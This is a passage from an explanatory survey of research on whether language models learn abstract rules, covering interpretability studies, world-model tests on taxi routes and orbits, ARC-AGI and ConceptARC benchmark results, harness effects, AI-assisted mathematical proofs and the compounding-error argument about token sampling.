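In the last comparison, every network answered nearly all new prompts of the familiar type correctly, so the researchers could not tell from accuracy which had learned the roles. When they swapped the tokens' roles, networks trained on a small vocabulary of fixed-role tokens failed.

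The compression argument predicts this pattern. A list of which tokens play which role is a short description of uniform data, but as the data become more varied, the rule becomes the shorter description. The transformer's design mattered much less than the variety of the data, and even a plain network with no attention reached a flip rate of 100%. However, the networks developed only the abstraction heads and applied the rule by a different method from Llama's. They also trained only on puzzles, so the experiment shows one way such heads can form, but it doesn't establish how Llama's formed.

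### Planned rhymes and two-step recall

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku performs a wider range of tasks. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the team replaced parts of the network with a trained substitute made of "features" that are easier to label. For each prompt, they graphed how the features influenced one another, then tested parts of the graph by changing those features in the original model.

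When Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas contributed to the answer, Austin. Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento, so the model was using the state as an intermediate step. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, another case of a shortcut alongside a more general method.

The team also gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write a rhyming second line. Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to that word. This is better evidence of planning than the GPT-J result, because changing the future word also changed the words before it. The plan covered only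 one line, though.

In another test, researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used many of the same features for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, and separate features determined the language of the answer.

The graphs show what information attention heads move, but not why the heads attend where they do. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among the successes. Haiku had also gone through post-training, so these abilities may not come from next-token prediction alone.

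### A taxi network with an incoherent map

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a representation of a world, ideally a homomorphism, meaning that changes in the representation mirror changes in the world. A network could represent each situation fairly well and still not meet this standard. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for such failures using routes through Manhattan. They trained transformers on sequences containing a starting point, a destination and directions such as "north" or "east". Some trained on shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly altered, and some on random walks.

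For new pairs of places, 96–99% of the networks' routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route network were the shortest. A linear probe could usually identify the current intersection. But checking one turn at a time can be misleading. For example, in a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, played until the grid is full, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

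Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same onward routes. The compression score measures how well a network follows this rule. Two different situations allow different onward routes, and the distinction score measures how much of that difference the network captures. A network with a perfect map would score 1 on both.

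| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The low distinction scores partly reflect the networks' training. Training only on shortest routes does little to make a network give any probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination. The low compression score is harder to explain this way. The shortest route onward doesn't depend on how the taxi reached the intersection, yet the shortest-route network often allowed different continuations for different routes to the same intersection.

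The researchers reconstructed a map from the random-walk network's routes. The map included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors added at the network's error rate, was much more accurate, so random errors alone don't explain the flaws in the network's map.

The incoherence also had practical effects. The researchers sometimes replaced a turn with the legal turn the network ranked lowest. Replacing 1% of turns reduced the shortest-route network's share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 6%. The random-walk network still completed about half its routes when they replaced 75% of turns.

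### Orbits without Newton's law

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applied to other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits learns Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect ($R^2$ above 0.9999).

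The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, which should follow

$$F = G\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and $r$ is the distance between them. They used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. On five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance plays no part. A simple model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

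This comparison puts the transformer at some disadvantage. When a sun is far heavier than a planet, the planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the training data contained little information about that mass, which is one of the quantities in the formula. The simulation also left out the pull of planets on one another, so ellipses were enough to predict every position. But Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies closer in mass, whose motions reveal more about both masses, and the new formula was also wrong. The network had learned to predict orbits without learning a law it could reuse for forces.

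*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) shows that a transformer can learn more of the physics under different conditions. When the network predicted positions as continuous quantities instead of tokens, and was trained on slightly noisy inputs, it learned to fit ellipses. When the researchers also restricted its attention to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a curve to the whole orbit, and it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces. The abstraction it learned therefore depended on the designers' choices as well as on the data.

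### ConceptARC at Scale

Researchers can use puzzles to look for abstraction in current language models. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ConceptARC groups such puzzles by concept, such as "inside and outside" or "count", but has only ten tasks for each. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates many more. The program combines a layout of objects, a rule for selecting some of them and an action to perform on them. For example, it might place red squares in and around a yellow frame, select those inside, and turn them green.

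The researchers generated 100 tasks for each of 16 concepts, or 1,600 in all. Each task has three worked examples and ten tests. They reviewed every task by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. An independent annotator identified the intended concept in 96.75% of cases.

Researchers tested eight open-weight reasoning models. All had gone through post-training and wrote out their reasoning before answering. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the tests right, followed by Gemma-4-31B with 58.00% and GPT-OSS-120B with 45.41%. Qwen3.5-27B did best at finding the centre of things (83%) and did well on "above and below" (73%). It did much worse at putting things in order (40%), judging whether they were the same or different (36%) and counting (33%). The researchers left out proprietary models, so these scores are not an upper limit for current AI.

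The results across the ten tests are more informative about abstraction. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one test on 93.21% of tasks but all ten on only 23.17%, so on 70% of tasks it solved some of the tests but not all. The 23.17% is between two extremes. It would have been about 63% if the model had either learned each rule perfectly or missed it completely, and about 1% if the model had an independent 63% chance of solving each test.

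Partial rules would produce this pattern, but so would mistakes in applying a correct rule, since one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Faulty puzzles are a less likely explanation, because on 68.88% of tasks at least one of the models solved each of the ten tests.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a much smaller network, VARC, directly on the worked examples. With three examples per task, it got 17.59% of the tests right and solved all ten tests on 2% of tasks. With 24 examples, those figures rose to 77.4% and 58.3%. For this network, at least, inconsistency came largely from having too few examples.

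The researchers recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal state right after it had read a task's three examples, and averaged this over eight sets of examples for each task. They measured how often a task's state was closer to that of a task that shared its action, concept or object-selection rule than to that of a task that didn't. Chance is 50%. In early layers, tasks with similar layouts were close together. In later layers, the action mattered more. At layer 39, the figure was 73.4% for the action, 64.5% for the concept and 57.7% for the selection rule. Tasks that involved moving objects, for example, tended to be close together even when they belonged to different concepts.

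Visual similarity explains little of this. When the researchers compared only tasks whose grids looked alike, the peak figure for actions fell only to 71.6%. But the evidence is correlational, because they did not change the model's internal states to see whether its answers changed. The weak result for selection is also hard to interpret, since the model may not represent which objects to change until it reads the test grid.

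### Coherent models or partial rules

The evidence about Othello appears contradictory. Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changes its predicted moves to match the edited board, but Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on Othello do not rely on the board when learning a new task. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network further on 100 labelled games, and checked whether it gave the same label to different move sequences that led to the same board. A transformer already trained to predict Othello moves did no better than one starting from random weights.

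An intervention shows that a network uses a representation for the task it trained on, while further training shows how readily it applies that representation to a different task. In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the board. It often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on these incorrect boards frequently matched those on the real ones. Next-token prediction rewards a network only for tracking differences between boards that affect the moves it has to predict. Othello-GPT's representation of the board is a real abstraction, since it works in positions the network has never seen, but it may be specialised for finding legal moves.

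Networks also seem to form more coherent representations when their training data cover the world more thoroughly. Vafa and colleagues applied their compression and distinction tests to the original Othello networks. The network trained on random games did well, but one trained on tournament games usually failed to recognise when different openings led to the same board. Similarly, the taxi network trained on random walks did better than the one trained on shortest routes. The amount of data could explain part of this, because there were more than a hundred times as many random Othello games as tournament ones. But it is unlikely to explain all of it, since the taxi network trained on altered street lengths had about ten times as many training routes as the shortest-route network and was no better at compression.

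Ordinary text resembles tournament games more than random ones, because people write for a purpose and rarely describe every possible situation. But text is also far more varied than taxi routes, and Li and Webb's results suggest that variety makes shortcuts less useful. Language models may therefore learn coherent rules for things that writers describe in many ways, and only partial rules for things they rarely describe or always describe in the same way.

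## Tests of abstraction in finished models

A language model with coherent rules for some subjects and partial rules for others should do well on ordinary problems and badly on altered versions of them. Researchers can test for this drop without examining the network's internals, which are usually inaccessible in commercial models. Nearly all the models in these tests had gone through post-training.

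### Analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2023) compared a post-trained version of GPT-3 with university students on several kinds of analogy. One kind used strings of letters. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, then i j k l should change to i j k m, because the rule replaces the last letter with its successor. GPT-3 matched or beat the students on most of the tests, with no solved examples in its prompt.

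But GPT-3 had seen the alphabet in order many times. Lewis and Mitchell put a rearranged alphabet in the prompt and posed the same kinds of problem using it. In an alphabet that begins g t b m k r, for example, g t b changes to g t m, so b m k should change to b m r. People stayed accurate, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse than with the normal alphabet. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites this result and a similar one by Hodel and West as evidence that the models were not robust to changes that don't affect people's performance.

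Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered problems also test counting. To find the successor of k, a model has to locate k in an unfamiliar list and read the next entry, and GPT-4 was poor at this. It could solve the altered problems when allowed to write and run code. So GPT-4 probably understood that the last item had to move forward by one, but without code its grasp of "next" depended partly on one familiar sequence.

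### Likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the training task to predict what mistakes language models would make. They reasoned that a network trained to predict likely text should be more accurate when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant, and should do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

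One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones. The choice of cipher also mattered, and a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

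Bayes' rule gives one way to understand such errors:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{answer})\,P(\text{input}\mid\text{answer}).$$

If a solver applies the cipher perfectly, the second factor is zero for every wrong sentence, so it doesn't matter how common the right one is. A solver that makes mistakes has to treat several sentences as possible. If the letters favour the right sentence over a wrong one by 1,000 to 1, but the wrong one is 10,000 times as common in ordinary English, the solver will prefer the wrong one by ten to one. On this account, the effect should shrink as models get more reliable at following the steps of a procedure.

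OpenAI trained o1-preview, a September 2024 model, by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that it did much better than earlier models on rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

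Some of the apparent improvement came from tests that had become too easy. o1-preview sorted ordinary lists about equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but when every word began with "i", it did substantially better in alphabetical order. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the rare cipher than on the common one, though its accuracy was nearly the same. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model may favour probable text while writing its reasoning, and may also favour lines of reasoning that lead to a plausible answer. Their experiments end with o1-preview, so it remains open whether models from 2025 and 2026 have the same bias. High scores on the old tasks would not rule it out, because o1-preview's bias in sorting appeared only on the harder lists.

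### Changed numbers and longer puzzles

Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. But the strongest models lost little, with GPT-4o staying at about 95% and o1-preview falling from 96% to about 93%. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, replied that the templates tended to produce larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder, and that chance could explain many of the differences. On 100 questions, the score of a model that is right 95% of the time has a standard error of about two points.

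Scores fell much further when the researchers added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. GPT-4o scored 63% on problems of this type, and o1-preview scored 77%. Anyone who pictures the kiwis would see that the small ones still count, so the models were probably using a shortcut that works on most school problems, where every number matters. However, the study did not test people for comparison, and schoolchildren make similar mistakes.

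*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on a puzzle that got longer while its rules stayed the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The same procedure works for any number of disks $n$, but it takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small cases, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of disks grew. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Even when the prompt included the procedure, the models failed at about the same size.

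Some of the failures came from flaws in the tests. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that several of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution and that long lists of moves could exceed output limits. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for the Tower of Hanoi, models succeeded with 15 disks, but this is weak evidence of reasoning because the program is a standard textbook exercise. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both tests. Models easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers once the puzzles were solvable. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still had difficulty at about eight disks, even when they could give the moves in stages.

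A collapse to zero also doesn't mean that a model lacks the rule, because errors compound as they do in exact-match scoring. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time will complete a ten-disk tower on 36% of attempts. At 99%, it will succeed about once in 30,000 attempts. The tower tests whether a model can apply a rule many times without error, which people usually need pencil and paper to do too.

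### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 the 480 puzzles of the original ConceptARC and asked for both the answer and the rule used to reach it. They compared the results with unpublished data on people who had attempted the same puzzles. Team members then judged whether each rule used the intended concept, fitted the examples in some other way, or did not fit them.

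In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. Claude stated that rule. Gemini proposed ranking the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. Gemini's rule fits the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary labels, and its answer for the test grid was wrong. In another puzzle, the solver has to find the middle colour of a row. Claude took the least frequent numbers and returned the second smallest, which happened to be the right colour.

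| Solver | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

o3 slightly outscored people, but it more often got there by a rule that would fail on other puzzles about the same concept. The human figure is less certain than it looks. The team could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers, because they were missing or unclear. If every one of those had been unintended, the human figure would be 26%, close to o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could well be smaller than 20 points. People also saw coloured pictures, while the models in this comparison saw grids of digits, which invite rules about digits.

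When the models received pictures, the pattern reversed. o3 produced the right grid on 29.2% of puzzles but stated the intended rule on 40.0%, so it often understood the puzzle but drew the wrong grid. In over 90% of the cases the team examined, the grid matched the stated rule, so the stated rules are a fairly good guide to what the models did.

The models' strategies were inconsistent, though. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only a little over half of the cases. This fits Mondorf and colleagues' finding, on their larger set of ConceptARC puzzles, that the best model often solved some of a task's ten tests but not all of them. An unintended rule may work in several cases before it fails. All three models date from 2025, and the team did not repeat the analysis with later ones.

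### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1, the original ARC, in 2019. Its grid puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects and shapes, and people take about 30 seconds on each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks. The best entry in a 2020 competition searched through combinations of hand-written operations and scored about 20%.

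In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on 100 private tasks at the lower of two computation levels and 88% at the higher. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in this model's training. The model had therefore trained extensively on the format, but it still had to find the rules of puzzles it had not seen.

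ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It keeps the grids but requires several steps of reasoning, with rules that build on one another. People take about five minutes per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that the released version of o3 scored 3%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's results table listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on the first version.

Part of this rise may come from practice. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles of this kind, check its solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. New puzzles would then closely resemble ones the model had practised. The foundation thinks something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. It gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a prompt that contained only digits and did not mention ARC-AGI, but the model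 wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which matches the benchmark's own colour code. This does not mean that the model had memorised the private answers, but it makes a high score weaker evidence of adapting to something new.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions, so it has to work out what its actions do, what counts as winning and how to win. Later levels combine what it learned on earlier ones. The designers made the private games different from the 25 public ones to make practice less useful. They used a game only if at least two out of ten people who had never seen it before could complete it.

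The score measures efficiency as well as success. If a typical good human player completes a level in $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the level is worth

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. An unfinished level gets nothing, and later levels count for more. The best model at launch scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models.

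Scores then rose sharply. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. The harness is the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model select notes to carry forward. A second harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it gets too long.

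| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

Astra's two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. When both runs used "high" effort, ARC Prize measured 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The harness also changes which of the November models ranks first.

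OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much. The harness its researchers examined in July discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Chollet told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but he accepted this as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

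The adapter score is probably the fairer measure of abstraction. The adapter gives the model no information about any game, and a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would play badly too. Some other harnesses contain human strategy. In an early test described in *ARC-AGI-3*, researchers built harnesses with three public games in mind. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one other game but left it at 0% on another. In that case, much of the skill was in the harness, and it worked only on games that suited it.

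### Symbolic world models

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize attributes much of this to how it kept track of unfamiliar games. The model turned a game's mechanics into logical rules and invented a shorthand for the current state. In one game, its notes began "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1", which recorded the level, the direction of a hub and the length of a mechanism. ARC Prize calls these notes compact symbolic world models.

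Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks need explicit symbols and rules. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls the observation "extraordinarily vindicating" and the system impressive, but says the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects problems on open-ended real-world tasks and better results where a computer can check the answer.

The notes support Marcus's view that symbolic models are useful for this kind of reasoning, but they don't show that designers have to build symbols in. Marcus acknowledges that little is known about how Astra works, and a network trained on text full of code and algebra could learn to write such notation by itself. Yang and colleagues had already found attention heads in Llama 3 that act on abstract variables, though the model has no separate symbolic part. It is also unclear how far Astra relied on the notes. The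 drop under the standard harness suggests it needed something in its earlier reasoning, but that reasoning contained plans and guesses as well as rules. A direct test would be to change one rule in the notes and check whether Astra's next moves changed to match.

### The December 2026 competition

ARC Prize also runs competitions in which entries must work offline on limited hardware. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in the 4 December results. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. The foundation plans a fourth version of ARC-AGI for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

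Much of the sceptics' case from 2024 and 2025 rested on puzzles like these, so the results weaken it considerably. The ConceptARC findings are a reason for some caution, because the competition scores measure whether a model's grids are correct, not whether it found the right rules. This is less of a problem for ARC-AGI-3, because a model with the wrong rule will usually waste moves or fail a later level that uses the rule differently.

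### New mathematics

A model that solves an open problem in mathematics can't have memorised the answer, as it might have with a puzzle, because nobody had written the answer down. The methods it uses may be familiar, but it has to find a combination of them that no one had found.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s about networks of points and lines. The conjecture says that if removing any single line from a network still leaves that line's two ends connected by another route, then some collection of closed loops uses every line exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces form such a collection, because each edge borders two faces. The conjecture also covers networks that can't be drawn on a flat page without lines crossing. OpenAI mentions this success in its account of the harness because the same model had scored only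 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Given that contrast, neither result should be treated as a measure of reasoning in general. *ARC-AGI-3* offers one explanation, that these models reason best where they have a lot of knowledge and a way to check their answers. They have both in mathematics but neither in an unfamiliar game.

The other case is the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's models proved that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, or about a century of agent time. The models must have been good at judging which routes were promising, because blind search can't explain the result. If each step of a 50-step argument offered ten plausible moves, there would be $10^{50}$ routes, and 10,000 agents could try only a negligible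 fraction of them.

It is less certain that the models found the approach themselves. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. Human involvement was acknowledged in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Faisal describes as the product of Alpöge working with Claude. The extent of human involvement matters for the claim about abstraction because choosing the main idea requires more reasoning beyond the training text than completing an argument that a person started, though both require some.

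### What next-token prediction can take credit for

None of these successes came from a base model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't separate their contributions. The harness also affects scores. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's mechanics as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.3% in the official harness, with no change to its parameters. Some of the difference arose because Zeng and colleagues reran the games where it had done poorly and kept the better scores.

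*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) is a rare description of a whole system, which starts from an open language model. On ARC-AGI-2, several agents write and test programs separately, and another component revises their answers. On ARC-AGI-3, each agent keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. One of the selected entries for each competition also used parameters from further reinforcement learning. The best entries scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the public leaderboards, and Frieder concludes that no single component was responsible for these scores.

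Some results suggest that prediction alone is not enough. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 the latest base models still did poorly on even the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. A base model here is one that answers without working through the problem first, so the result doesn't separate what the model has learned from whether it gets a chance to use it step by step. A high score on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't require language training. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, more than ten times o3's 2025 score, although on a different set of tasks.

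There is also a good argument that pretraining contributed much of the stronger systems' ability. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already produces occasionally, and a network with random parameters would essentially never write a valid proof or a working program for a game. Pretraining makes such attempts common enough for later training to improve them. Pretraining is therefore necessary in practice for systems of this kind, but the argument leaves open whether the base model could already solve the problem on a rare attempt or whether later training taught it something new. To find out, researchers have to give the same problems to a base model and its post-trained version, with the same number of attempts and the same harness.

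## Trials of sampling methods

A language model outputs only probabilities, and a separate program picks each token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. It usually gives the same answer every time, but a promising opening can lead to a poor answer. Picking tokens at random according to their probabilities gives more variety, but sooner or later it picks a bad one. Researchers have tried many alternatives. None of them changes the model's parameters, so researchers can use them to find out what a base model can already do.

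### The argument that errors compound

LeCun's best-known objection to language models concerns bad tokens. In the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, supposes that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

With a 1% error rate per token, a 200-token answer contains an error about 87% of the time. Reducing the rate to 0.1% only postpones the problem, since the chance of a correct answer still halves about every 700 tokens. LeCun concluded that the problem can't be fixed without a major redesign, and was still calling such models "doomed" in September 2025, according to the trade site PPC Land.

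The arithmetic is right, so the argument depends on its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from an error.

Some versions of the argument, including Bachmann and Nagarajan's formalisation, also assume that only one answer is acceptable, so writing "begin" instead of "start" would count as an error. LeCun's version doesn't need this assumption, because $e$ covers only tokens that rule out every correct answer. But this makes $e$ hard to measure and much smaller than the rate at which a model departs from a reference text.

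LeCun has called independence a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts from an interview. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most of the risk comes from a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives. If an answer has $k$ of these, then

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

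where $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the error rates for key tokens and all others. With 20 key tokens, a 1% error rate on each and almost no other errors, the answer is correct 82% of the time, whether it has 200 tokens or 2,000. However, this works only if longer answers don't contain proportionally more key tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If that share stayed constant as answers got longer, accuracy would still fall exponentially. They hypothesise that it shrinks, but they have not fitted their formula to data.

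The ability to recover from errors makes a bigger difference. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token and a 10% chance of getting back on track at each later one, it will be on track about 91% of the time, however long the answer is. Recovery helps when only the final answer matters, but not when every line must be right, as in a list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi. Miranda proposes testing whether a formula that includes recovery fits real success rates better than LeCun's, but reports no results.

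Each error could also make later errors more likely, as in a simple model described in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026). If the error rate starts at 1% and grows by a hundredth of its value at each step, it reaches about 7% by step 200. The paper does not estimate these parameters from data. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) argues that the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning, but it bases the exponential form on an indirect measurement.

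Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that compounding errors are a failure to carry out a plan, which the model may still have learned. If it has, a program that detects errors and backtracks could help the model carry out the plan. The long proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 show that whole systems can avoid LeCun's limit, since thousands of agents can make separate attempts and discard the failures. The proofs are weaker evidence that a model can avoid the limit in a single uninterrupted answer.

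### Exposure bias

One error may lead to another because teacher forcing never trains a model to continue from its own mistakes. An unusual mistake may therefore put the model in a situation that its training never covered. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias.

The evidence on how much exposure bias matters is mixed. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that it made generated text somewhat worse, but the effect was limited and did not grow when the model continued from longer passages. Models tended to recover by themselves. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) compared the total error over a passage with the average error per step and concluded that errors do accumulate. It also found that perplexity does not capture this accumulation, which is expected because perplexity measures predictions on existing text rather than on text the model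 generated.

Both studies predate today's large models, so they show that the problem can occur but not how serious it is now. Reinforcement learning should reduce the mismatch because it trains a model on its own attempts, so exposure bias is mainly a concern for base models.

### Temperature, top-k, nucleus and min-p

One way to avoid bad tokens is to sample improbable ones less often or exclude them. A model's vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, most of which would make no sense at any given point. If these tokens have a combined probability of 1% at each step, plain sampling will pick at least one in 87% of 200-token answers.

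Temperature changes all the probabilities. The program raises each one to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescales them to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, which favours the likely tokens, while a temperature above 1 makes the choice more even. The other three methods remove tokens and rescale what is left:

- Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.
- Nucleus sampling, or top-p, adds tokens in order of probability until their total reaches a threshold $p$.
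- Min-p keeps tokens whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most probable token's.

Here is what each does to the same five possible continuations of "She put the key in the", rounded to the nearest percent:

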